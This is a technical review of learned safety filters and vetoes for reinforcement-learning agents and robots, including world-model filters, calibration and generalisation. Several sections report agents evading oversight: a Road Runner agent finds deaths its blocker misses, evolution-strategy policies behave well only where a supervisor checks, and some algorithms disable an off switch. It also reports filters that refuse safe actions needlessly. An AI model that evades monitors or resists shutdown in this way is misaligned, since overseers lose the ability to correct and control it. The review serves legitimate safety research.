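If the encoder gives a safe scene and a dangerous scene the same latent state, no classifier can tell them apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. The maze contained a block that was visible in the camera images but not in the ball's position and speed readings. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action caused a collision in one scene and was safe in the other.

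Of the three filters, one used the latent state of an ordinary world model, another used a world model trained partly on safety labels, and the third had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each was calibrated to miss about 2% of dangerous actions overall.

| Latent state used by the filter | Scene pairs told apart | Block collisions missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
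| Ordinary world model | 0% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model also trained on safety labels | 10% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 86% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

The ordinary world model had dropped the block from its latent state. Its encoder learned mainly by predicting its own next output, which it could apparently do well without recording the block's position. Calibration hid the problem because the filter met its overall target of 2% while missing 15% of the dangers caused by the block. It met that target by refusing many safe actions, which often left the ball short of its goal. The separate encoder largely solved both problems, although the experiment covers only one simulated environment.

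The choice of image network also matters. In *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared filters built on several pretrained networks. They either froze each network or fine-tuned it, which means training it further along with the filter. The table shows results for three of the networks in three simulated tasks. In the first, a humanoid puts an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl with its hand. In the other two, a car drives around hazards, with the camera either overhead or on the car. The researchers counted violations in time steps, so a car that stays in a hazard for ten steps adds ten. Task success is in brackets.

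| Image network | Humanoid | Car, overhead camera | Car, onboard camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 (36%) | 8.18 (98%) | 61.06 (100%) |
| DINOv2, frozen | 1.28 (34%) | 4.96 (98%) | 48.62 (44%) |
| DINOv2, fine-tuned | 0.42 (44%) | 0.60 (98%) | 30.68 (26%) |
| VC-1, frozen | 4.76 (2%) | 8.92 (98%) | 53.48 (38%) |
| VC-1, fine-tuned | 1.74 (0%) | 7.26 (98%) | 19.40 (24%) |
| R3M, frozen | 1.88 (38%) | 8.44 (98%) | 73.42 (86%) |
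| R3M, fine-tuned | 0.44 (50%) | 7.90 (98%) | 48.52 (32%) |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of the 18 combinations of network and task that Tabbara and colleagues tested. Six of the 18 frozen filters caused more violations than no filter. The DINOv2 version in the table, which summarises the whole image in one short list of numbers, was the most consistent. But most fine-tuned filters became too cautious in the onboard-camera task. Fine-tuning also changes the latent state, so the original world model no longer matches it. The fine-tuned filters therefore scored the proposed action directly instead of predicting its result first.

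Recognising hazards more accurately does not always make a filter safer. In the onboard-camera task, a fine-tuned classifier's output had a correlation of 0.79 with the real distance to hazards when it used VC-1, and 0.93 when it used a more detailed DINOv2 representation. Yet the DINOv2 filter had 36 violations per episode, compared with 19 for the VC-1 filter, with similar task success. A filter also has to estimate whether the car can still avoid the hazard.

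### Escapes that exist only in the world model

An error in the transition model can make a doomed state look safe. Suppose the world model wrongly predicts that the arm can catch the sliding glass and return it to the spot 10 cm from the edge. The value of the sliding state then rises from −5 to 2, and the filter allows the shove. One wrongly predicted escape is enough, because the recursion values each state by the best route available from it.

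A filter can also make the opposite error and block actions needlessly. Nakamura and colleagues trained one version of the car's world model on recordings without any right turns. The resulting filter rated states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how prediction errors delay the veto. They trained a filter for a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The world model kept underestimating how far the car would move, so the filter intervened too late and the car crashed. In another simulation, ordinary prediction errors delayed the filter until a vase had tilted too far for the robot arm to save it. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) adds that encoder errors grow as later stages build on them.

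Cao and Bansal's solution compares each predicted latent state with the one the encoder produces after the robot has moved. If recent predictions have been poor, the filter evaluates a wider range of possible next states and uses the lowest safety value among them. This method detected the change in the car's speed. A filter that treats unfamiliar predictions as failures missed the change, because it relies on disagreement between networks and they all made the same error.

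The experiments also included 480 runs in which a real robot arm had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the tomato forward, the original latent filter prevented few failures, while the new one prevented most of them. With delayed camera images, the best of the other filters prevented half as many failures as the new one. The new filter can respond only after observing some prediction errors, so it may act too late if the first large error is the accident itself.

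### Dangers the camera cannot see

Even a perfect encoder cannot recover information that the sensors never recorded. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* tested this with a real robot arm holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with both an ordinary camera and an infrared one, but failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 with only the ordinary camera.

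A standard accuracy test would have given little warning of this. A classifier using ordinary images was right about overheating in 87% of frames, but most frames were safe, so even a poor classifier would score well. The researchers therefore also estimated mutual information, which measures how much an image reduces uncertainty about whether the wax is too hot. Ordinary images removed about 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images about 80%.

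In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but the damage became visible only after it left. The filter trained on ordinary images kept the vehicle in the hot area because its fallback policy had learned to avoid images of failure. This made overheating certain, although the vehicle never looked damaged.

For the real pan, the researchers improved the filter by adding infrared images during training only. They trained the world model to reconstruct both the ordinary and infrared images from the ordinary image alone, and the new filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The world model had apparently learned that lifting the pan cools the wax. But the filter still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so it usually lifted the pan earlier than the filter with infrared input did, and at more varied temperatures.

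With the bottle of rice mentioned in the section on safety critics, the camera can show a spill once it happens, but not whether the opaque bottle is full. Using the camera alone, the world model and classifier gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the movements that caused a spill. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened only once in 50 trials.

With the calibrated thresholds described earlier, each filter allowed a spill in 7 of 50 new trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed the movement 60% of the time and the camera-only filter 18%. Calibration made the camera-only filter as safe as the one with touch, but only by blocking most harmless movements, because it still could not distinguish a full bottle from an empty one.

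## How the task policy adapts to being overridden

In the Atari game Road Runner, a coyote chases a bird along a road, and the bird scores points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote. Saunders and colleagues counted any death on Level 1 as a catastrophe. The bird can easily avoid dying there by running away, but learning agents tend to discover that dying at a precise moment makes them repeat part of Level 1, where they score more than on the harder Level 2. The agent could therefore gain points from a catastrophe, whereas in Pong it gained nothing by entering the forbidden zone.

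With an early version of the blocker, deaths were rare, apart from a few brief spikes, until the agent had played about 16 million frames. The death rate then rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent moving along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. The blocker still prevented the usual way of dying for points but missed this one, presumably because the agent's position looked unlike those in the training images.

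Saunders and colleagues then made the 20-minute label correction mentioned earlier, checking the blocker's 20,000 training frames, and retrained it.

| Oversight | Deaths per frame | Average interval between deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 200 frames |
| Early blocker | 0.002 | 500 frames |
| Blocker retrained on corrected labels | 0.0001 | 10,000 frames |

The repair used the original frames, so labelling mistakes probably contributed to the problem, along with the unfamiliar position. Even at the lowest rate in the table, 16 million frames would contain about 1,600 deaths. In preliminary experiments, the agent had also found different weaknesses in an even earlier blocker.

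### How reward learning finds a veto's errors

The agent did not need to know anything about the blocker to get past it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions partly at random and becomes more likely to repeat those that lead to more reward. This agent received a penalty when the blocker caught an attempt to die, but avoided the penalty and went on to collect extra points when the blocker missed one. A few lucky misses were enough to make another more likely. Saunders and colleagues describe this as a random search for adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

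Suppose a game has 1,000 equally common ways to die and the blocker recognises 999 of them. At first, one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and the blocker looks 99.9% accurate. If dying increases reward, the task policy will eventually use only the way that works. The blocker will then miss every attempt, even though it has not changed, because the task policy determines which cases it receives.

This also makes the number of blocks a poor measure of safety. Suppose the agent makes 100 dangerous attempts an hour and the blocker misses one in 1,000, so there is one catastrophe every ten hours. After further training, the agent makes only one attempt an hour, but the blocker misses all of them. The log now contains no blocks, but catastrophes are ten times as frequent. Designers need a separate record of harm, such as the count of deaths in Road Runner, to tell a safer policy from one whose dangerous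 actions the blocker misses.

### Interruptions that leave the agent's goal unchanged

An agent may also learn to avoid being overridden. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it indoors, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside falls to 0.5, and the robot learns to stay inside. Its owner wanted to protect it from rain, but the shutdowns taught it to neglect the more important job.

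Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, despite repeated interruptions, it comes to act as though nobody will ever interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has this property. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does not, because it learns the value of the actions the agent takes, including those forced by interruptions. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible by having it estimate the value of the next step using an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption forced a different one.

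The proof requires the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must sometimes fail. One permitted schedule makes an interruption succeed with probability $1 - c/\log t$ at step $t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, about 7% of interruptions would still fail after a million steps. A smaller $c$ makes failures rarer but gives the agent less experience of the actions that interruptions prevent. Occasional failures are acceptable when a robot only risks getting wet. A blocker meant to stop every catastrophe from the start would not let the agent keep trying every action, so the theorem does not establish what an agent will learn under it.

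### Decision processes with modified actions

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extended this analysis from interruptions to any kind of override. Their modified-action Markov decision process is a tuple $(S, A, P_S, P_A, R, \gamma)$, which adds $P_A$ to the ordinary definition. $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ is the probability that the agent carries out action $a$ in state $s$ when its task policy is $\pi$. For example, if the task policy chooses "fire" 30% of the time and "left" 70% of the time, and a veto replaces "fire" with "left", then $P_A$ for "left" is 100%. $P_A$ can also depend on the whole task policy, such as when a supervisor tests the policy in a simulator before letting it act.

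The result depends on how the algorithm estimates future reward. Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected future reward after the agent carries out $a$ in state $s$, rather than a measure of danger. All three of the following algorithms move $Q(s,a)$ towards the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next state $s'$, but they calculate that estimate differently:

- **Q-learning** uses $\max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, the value of the best action, whether or not the veto would allow it.
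- **Virtual Sarsa** uses $Q(s',a')$ for an action $a'$ drawn from the task policy. It is essentially the modified Sarsa of Orseau and Armstrong.
- **Empirical Sarsa** uses $Q(s',a')$ for the action $a'$ that the agent carries out after any override.

The estimates in Q-learning and virtual Sarsa do not depend on $P_A$, so if these algorithms converge, they learn the policy that would be best with no override. Empirical Sarsa's estimates account for future overrides but not for a possible override of the current action. Its equations sometimes have no solution, and then it cannot converge.

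A fourth approach, direct reward maximisation, tries out whole policies and keeps those that earn the most, as evolution strategies do. Because the total reward reflects every override, this approach can favour policies that weaken the veto in two ways. A policy may steer towards states with less supervision, which Langlois and Everitt call an adversarial state incentive. It may also choose its actions to avoid triggering the override, which they call an adversarial policy incentive. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, while Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

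Langlois and Everitt tested all four on a task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to act in a simulation or in reality. Doing the job properly earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real attempt and the agent loses 3. In 10% of episodes, the environment sends the agent to the place it did not choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules, and the last row shows an honest policy for comparison.

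| Algorithm | Place chosen | Behaviour in simulation | Behaviour attempted in reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits flaw | Exploits flaw | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits flaw | Exploits flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does job properly | Exploits flaw | 2.7 |
| Honest policy | Reality | Does job properly | Does job properly | 1.8 |

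Each algorithm learned the same behaviour in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies received the most reward by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa are preferable despite their low reward, because their repeated attempts make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides has a drawback when the override represents damage. In another test, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but many of its actions then became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa drank it, and the other two algorithms avoided it. In a test with an off switch, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, and the other two disabled it.

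### An example with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot can take a corridor or a yard, and driving fast is dangerous on both routes. In the corridor, it earns 10 for driving fast and 6 for driving carefully. In the yard, it earns 8 for fast and 4 for careful driving. A veto in the corridor stops the robot when it tries to drive fast, so it earns 0. The robot drove fast on both routes a few times before the veto was installed, so it has learned how much fast driving earns.

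The table shows what each algorithm learns in three situations. In the second, the veto wrongly allows fast driving close to the wall, which earns 9. In the third, a flawless veto covers both routes.

| Algorithm | Corridor veto, no gap | Corridor veto with gap | Flawless veto on both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Corridor, blocked: 0 | Corridor, blocked: 0 | Corridor, blocked: 0 |
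| Empirical Sarsa | Yard, fast: 8 | Yard, fast: 8 | Blocked on either route: 0 |
| Direct reward maximisation | Yard, fast: 8 | Corridor, fast by the wall: 9 | Corridor, careful: 6 |

Q-learning values the corridor at 10, the reward for driving fast there if nothing stopped it, so it keeps entering the corridor and the veto stops it every time. Empirical Sarsa learns that the corridor ends in a stop, so it drives dangerously in the yard instead. It does not use a gap in the veto, because in the corridor it would still propose the blocked action worth 10 over the permitted one worth 9. Direct reward maximisation uses the gap when there is one. It is also the only method that delivers the parcel safely, and it does so only when the veto is flawless and covers both routes.

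A task policy that doesn't learn from the veto has no incentive to get around it, but it keeps proposing dangerous actions, any of which the veto might miss. Learning from the veto lets the policy do the task well within the veto's limits, but also teaches it where those limits fail. Which problem is worse depends largely on how good the veto is.

Designers can change what an agent learns by choosing which action to store after an override. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends storing the action actually taken, because otherwise the agent credits results to actions that were never taken. If Q-learning stores the proposed action instead, as Recovery RL does for its task policy, the override becomes part of the environment. In this example, Q-learning would then choose the same routes as direct reward maximisation. Langlois and Everitt note that storing the proposed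 action would also teach the agent to avoid the whisky.

### Training with the veto switched on

Most recent work trains the task policy to take the veto into account. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that this need not reduce performance in the long run. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which changes an action only if it might take the agent out of the viability kernel. The agent can therefore still follow the best safe policy, and an unsafe policy can't do better than that once the filter has corrected its actions. A policy that is optimal under the filter is thus as good as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on after training.

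The policy can still take an unsafe action that the veto misses. By the same reasoning, the optimal policy will take that action if it leads to the most reward. The theorem therefore does not rule out what happened in Road Runner.

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car, with five training runs for each of two tasks. The first used a learned safety value and allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred in training without a filter. The second, which allowed no violations, simulated the fallback policy after each proposed action to check that the policy could stop the car safely. Policies trained with either filter scored at least as well as those trained without one.

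Adding a veto only after training works less well than training the policy with it, because the policy may keep proposing actions that the veto rejects. Control engineers call the resulting back-and-forth chattering. Zhang and colleagues compared both approaches on a simulated car rewarded for driving in a circle without crossing a boundary. A policy trained through their learned filter scored 19.2 and was safe in every episode, while one trained without adapting to the filter scored 9.0 and was safe in 98.4% of episodes. They suggest that the unadapted policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the filter's training data and made a good filter harder to learn.

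In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect in a game between two simulated four-legged robots. Each robot tries to reach the other's end of the field and loses if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Policies trained with a learned filter won 76.5% of their games. Adding the filter to four kinds of policy trained without it raised their share of safe games by up to 22 percentage points, but changed their win rates by no more than 7 points. In a version with separate attackers and defenders, the filter reduced the win rate of one of these policies from 68% to 46% without making it safer.

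Unlike these tasks, another experiment by Zhang and colleagues offered a large reward for getting past the filter. A simulated object moving along a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, but the reward was highest 2 units away. With the filter trained normally, the object stayed within the limit in every episode where this was possible. The researchers then reduced the maximum weight that the filter's training gave to predicted danger relative to leaving the proposed action unchanged. At half the normal weight, the object stayed within the limit in 99.99% of these episodes. At a quarter, it did so in only 0.01%, and the task policy earned more reward. A learned filter can therefore withstand a policy with a strong incentive to cross the boundary, at least in a very simple system, but a moderately weaker filter may fail almost completely.

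### Dependence and penalties for blocked actions

A policy that trains with a veto may never learn to manage without it. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, measured this with a simulated drone flying a figure of eight. Their filter used equations for the drone's motion, so it was not a learned veto. They penalised the policy for each correction by subtracting

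$$\alpha\,\lVert a_{\text{proposed}} - a_{\text{executed}} \rVert^2$$

from its reward, so a correction twice as large cost four times as much. They then tested each policy with and without the filter. The highest possible score was 250.

| Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 214.1 | 31.2 |
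| Filter, $\alpha = 10$ | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filter, $\alpha = 100$ | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a small penalty, the policy relied on the filter's corrections so heavily that it could hardly fly the course without them. With $\alpha = 10$, removing the filter did not change the average score. Every policy still broke the safety limits without the filter, though less often with larger penalties. Good performance without a veto therefore doesn't show that the policy is safe without it.

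Penalties are riskier with a learned veto, because they apply only to the danger it detects. In the two-route example, a penalty of 5 for each block would make fast driving in the middle of the corridor worth −5, but fast driving by the wall would still earn 9. A bigger penalty gives the policy more reason to avoid detection, without reducing the reward for danger the veto misses. Needless blocks also do more harm, because the policy learns to avoid the useful actions they penalise.

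The penalty also has to apply to the overridden action. If Q-learning stores only the substitute action, it lowers its estimate for stopping, while its estimate for the fast driving that caused the stop remains at 10.

### Retraining or removing the veto

Once a task policy has changed, designers can retrain the veto on its new behaviour. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human overseer back to label more data when the agent starts to reach different states. Eisele and colleagues build retraining into their method. They train a filter on the latest task policy, inside a learned model of the environment, until the filter passes a safety test. They then train the task policy under that filter, collect new data, update the model, and repeat.

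Retraining the veto keeps its training data closer to the states where it will be used, but each new veto may have new gaps that the task policy then trains against. If the model does not contain a danger, the designers may discover a gap only after the agent has exploited it. That is acceptable in an Atari game but could be very expensive with a real robot. A retrained veto can also forget older dangers, so Zhang and colleagues keep a large store of past experience that includes unsafe and nearly unsafe moments.

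A filter does not always need retraining for a new task policy. When Zhang and colleagues froze their finished filter and trained a new task policy under it, the simulated car scored 18.5 and was still safe in every episode. But the new policy had the same task as the old one, so this was a limited test of how well the filter would handle new behaviour.

Removing the veto after training is more ambitious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter made large corrections to a drifting car early in training and fewer as the policy improved. The drone results show why such a policy has to be tested with the filter off before anyone concludes that it no longer needs the filter.

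In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) designed training so that the safety filter could be removed afterward. In simulation, they filtered a humanoid robot's actions and also rewarded the policy for proposing actions that met the filter's safety condition. The real robot then avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without the filter. The safety condition was a formula, so the reward did not depend on a classifier that the policy could fool. A learned veto could provide a similar reward, but the policy would then learn the veto's mistakes along with its correct decisions.

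Some systems are designed to depend on the override. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained controllers that choose both a command and how long to wait before the next one. Controllers trained with a safety override learned to wait longer and needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than those trained without it. The override made those long waits practical, so an engineer who removed it would also have to retrain the controller.

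## How learned vetoes perform in situations missing from their training data

Designers usually judge a learned veto by its errors on examples held back from training. This test shows how well the veto handles similar examples, but an agent that moves to a new building or learns a new behavior will also meet situations unlike them.

### What a held-out test can show

Suppose a blocker stops all 120 catastrophic actions in a test set, the same number Saunders and colleagues needed to train their Pong blocker. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the rate is $p$ and the cases are independent, the chance of a perfect score is $(1-p)^{120}$, which is 5% when $p$ is about 2.5%. The designers can therefore be 95% confident that the blocker misses no more than about 2.5% of such actions.

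If a blocker catches all $n$ catastrophic actions in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is roughly $3/n$. To show that the miss rate is below 0.1%, designers would need to test the blocker on about 3,000 catastrophic actions without a miss. At the pace of the Pong experiment, a person would take 110 hours to collect them.

Independent cases are also hard to get. Successive frames of a game are almost identical, so 120 frames from ten episodes may provide little more evidence than ten independent cases. If a blocker catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence.

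The limit applies only to cases drawn the same way as the test cases. Suppose 10% of the dangerous actions during use are of a kind missing from the test, and the blocker misses all of them. Its overall miss rate is at least 10%, whatever the test showed. Adding more test cases of the old kind would not reveal the problem.

### Conformal calibration

In conformal calibration, the designers choose an acceptable miss rate $\delta$ and the method finds a veto threshold that achieves it, whereas an ordinary test measures the miss rate of a threshold that is already fixed. The designers collect $n$ dangerous actions not used in training, and the veto gives each a danger score. The threshold is the $k$-th lowest of these scores, where $k$ is $\delta(n+1)$ rounded down.

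With 119 dangerous actions and $\delta = 5\%$, the threshold is the sixth-lowest score. A new dangerous action is equally likely to take any of the 120 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 6 in 120 chance of scoring below the threshold and getting through. As *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* explains, this method works even for a badly trained veto. Such a veto typically blocks more actions needlessly because its scores are poor. The method needs at least 99 examples for a miss rate of 1%.

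The ranking argument requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new scores is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source meet this condition. Examples of a new kind of danger may not, because the veto might give them all low scores. Conformal calibration, like an ordinary test, can therefore miss new kinds of danger.

The guaranteed 5% miss rate is also an average over all the calibration sets that the designers might have drawn. With 119 examples, about one set in 13 would produce a threshold that misses more than 8% of dangerous actions. The rate is an average over kinds of danger too, so calibration did not reveal that the maze filter failed to detect the block.

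When conditions do stay the same, the method can work well with little data. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watched a drone and stopped any flight that became unsafe. The system stores the state in which each unsafe flight ended and warns when the drone approaches a similar state. The researchers also tested it in simulation, using crashes as the labels, on a policy that crashed in 52% of its flights. After calibration on 25 unsafe flights, with a permitted miss rate of 20%, the system prevented every collision in 50 test flights.

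Feldman and colleagues calibrate on one state per flight because separate flights are independent, while successive moments of one flight are not. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* calibrates on whole trajectories for a similar reason. The guarantee for the drone covers only the errors of the policy that the person watched, and a retrained policy may fail in other places.

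Switching on a calibrated veto changes which states the agent reaches, which can break the condition the calibration relies on. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) acknowledges that its filter may switch between policies differently in use than it did during calibration. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026), which studies cruise control, concludes that a filter changed by its own calibration needs recalibration or another bound.

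Another option is to keep adjusting during use. The method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) updates its working error rate $\alpha_t$ after every prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - err_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target error rate, $\lambda$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $err_t$ is 1 after a wrong prediction and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, one error lowers the working rate by 0.0095, which makes the next predictions more cautious. Nineteen correct predictions then undo the change. These adjustments keep the long-run error rate near the target even when conditions shift, but the system has to make errors to adjust. That is acceptable for small errors in predicting a vehicle's motion, but it would not help a veto if its first error allows an accident.

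### Four kinds of novelty

A situation can differ from the training data in several ways, and the block task from *Recovery RL* can illustrate each of them:

- New surroundings with known dangers: the blocks stand in a different arrangement, but toppling one is still the only danger.
- New dangers: somebody leaves a glass of water among the blocks, and no training example shows a spill.
- Changed dynamics or bodies: the table is more slippery or the arm is longer, so familiar movements have different results.
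- New behaviour by the task policy: the scene is unchanged, but the policy starts sliding the red block out instead of lifting it, and so reaches states that nobody recorded.

A task policy trained against a veto can develop new behaviour even when the world stays the same, as the Road Runner agent did when it moved to the top of the screen. Several kinds of novelty can also occur together. For example, a longer arm may lead the task policy to approach the blocks from a new direction.

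### Why different rules can fit the same interventions

In Space Invaders, the person's early interventions all concerned the leftmost of the three barriers. A blocker trained on those frames could have learned to stop the agent from shooting any barrier, or to stop it from firing on the left side of the screen. Both rules would match the person's decisions and score perfectly on a test set from the same games. They would lead to different decisions only when the agent was under the middle or right barrier.

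The number of rules that fit a blocker's training data grows quickly as objects vary in more features. Suppose a person stops a kitchen robot from touching tall, blue, glass objects and lets it touch short, red, plastic ones. These three features have eight combinations, and the data cover only two. A blocker could treat each of the other six as dangerous or acceptable, so $2^6 = 64$ rules fit the data. The person may have meant only to protect glass, which is one of those rules.

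Which rule a network learns depends on its design and training as well as on the data. The designers need examples on which the likely rules give different answers, such as a short red glass, because more recordings of tall blue glasses would not distinguish between those rules. Saunders and colleagues did something similar by starting some Space Invaders episodes under the other barriers. They knew which cases were missing, but designers often do not know which features always occur together in their data.

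### Lava in unfamiliar places

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) was the first direct study of blockers in new surroundings. Its agent moved around a 5-by-5 grid with one goal and one square of lava. It learned on a fixed set of maps, then had a single attempt at each unseen map. Stepping into the lava counted as a catastrophe, while running out of time was an acceptable failure. In a harder version, the agent saw only the squares around it and uncovered the map as it moved.

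The agent was free to enter the lava during training, and the system recorded whether each action led to a catastrophe. The blocker, a separate network, then learned to predict catastrophes from these records, without human labels. On an unseen map, the agent took its highest-ranked action that the blocker allowed. If the blocker blocked every action, the attempt ended.

Agents without a blocker still stepped into lava on unseen maps, even after training on 1,000 others. The blocker made this less common. But when trained on more than 100 maps, agents with a blocker solved fewer unseen maps than agents without one. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker was too cautious and ended some attempts unnecessarily. Averaging the estimates of nine separately trained agents also reduced catastrophes.

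This was a mild form of novelty. The lava always looked the same and was always one step away when the blocker had to act, and the unseen maps came from the same source as the training maps. Even so, the agents needed many training maps. Each agent trained for a million episodes, but an agent trained on ten maps saw only ten lava layouts.

Kenton and colleagues also used CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs and jumps towards a coin and can fall into lava. They tried combining the choices of five agents and using dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, but did not test a blocker. Combining agents helped slightly with ten training levels and made little difference with more, while dropout performed worse than an ordinary agent. A likely reason for these weak results is that the agent can't avoid a fall just before it happens, since the fatal decision is the jump several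 steps earlier.

When the five agents had trained on ten levels, their disagreement about how well the game was going still improved predictions of whether an agent would fall into lava on the next step. It helped less with predictions ten steps ahead, or when the agents had trained on more levels. But an agent one step from the lava is usually already in the air, so the most accurate warnings came too late to prevent the fall.

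### Unfamiliar robots

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) tested in *CrossSafe* whether a filter can protect a robot body it was not trained on. They simulated five two-armed robots doing five tasks, such as stacking blocks, with an obstacle in the way. The filter uses camera images and a description of the robot's links and joints to estimate what a movement would do on that body. The researchers trained it on four robots and tested it on all five, repeating this until each robot had been left out once. The tasks and the type of obstacle stayed the same.

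The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision. The planner that proposed the movements ignored the obstacle.

| Robot | No filter | Robot included in filter's training | Robot left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

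On average, the filter kept about three-fifths of its benefit on an unseen robot, but results varied widely between robots. The Piper robot had more collisions with the filter than without it. The filter helped the Franka-Panda only slightly; that robot has seven joints in each arm, while the others have six. Two robots did better when the filter had not trained on them. Each figure in the last column comes from a single trained filter, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of this variation.

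The filter took control for 13.2% of steps on familiar robots and 9.2% on unseen ones, which suggests that some of the extra collisions happened because it failed to intervene. Training on several robots did help, since filters trained on only one allowed collisions in 54.4% of episodes on the others. The test may overstate how unfamiliar the unseen robots were, because the filter relied on a pretrained network whose training data could have included them.

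The collision rate is also already high on familiar robots, at 40%, which may be partly due to the discount factor. At 25 decisions per second, a factor of 0.9 gives an average horizon of 0.4 seconds, which leaves little time to move two arms out of the way.

### Constraints specified by an image

To build its image-specified filter, *AnySafe* first trains a network to judge how similar two scenes are in ways that matter for safety, such as the positions of objects. It then trains the filter inside a world model, using random images from that model's training data as the failures to avoid.

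In simulation, the filter received 50 different images showing where a car must not go. Its fallback policy kept the car safe for 92.4% of the starting positions where escape was possible, compared with 90.8% for a similar filter trained on one fixed area. Without the network that judges similarity, the rate fell to 83.6%. That version compared the world model's latent states directly, and these did not reflect what mattered for safety.

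When a real robot arm swept small objects across a table, the filter kept the objects out of regions the user had specified by image. It also recognised a forbidden region that a set of fixed filters all missed, which lay between two of the regions used to train them.

Only the choice of forbidden region was new. The table, the objects and the type of failure were the same as in training, and the researchers say their method adapts only to images seen during world-model training. An image of a burning towel would be outside its range. The conformal guarantee covers the judgment that two scenes are similar, but not the filter's prediction of whether the robot can still avoid such a scene.

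### Constraints specified in words

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) let the user name the object to avoid, for example with "avoid the milk box". They trained the filter in simulation with a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book, then tested it with a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. They kept the layout and the type of instruction the same.

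Each test scene contained a forbidden object and a permitted one. The controller drove the robot towards the forbidden object in one run and the permitted object in another, so a perfect filter would result in contact with 0% of forbidden objects and 100% of permitted ones.

| Task and objects | Touched forbidden object | Touched permitted object |
|---|---|---|
| Grabbing, familiar objects | 26% | 74% |
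| Grabbing, unseen objects | 52% | 60% |
| Wiping, familiar objects | 38% | 56% |
| Wiping, unseen objects | 56% | 70% |

In the grabbing task, the gap in intervention rates between permitted and forbidden objects shrank from 48 percentage points to 8. The filter still intervened with unseen objects, but it barely distinguished the one the user had named. In the wiping task, the gap changed little, from 18 points to 14, but the filter intervened less with both objects. Tabbara and colleagues describe these results as partial transfer, which overstates the result for the grabbing task.

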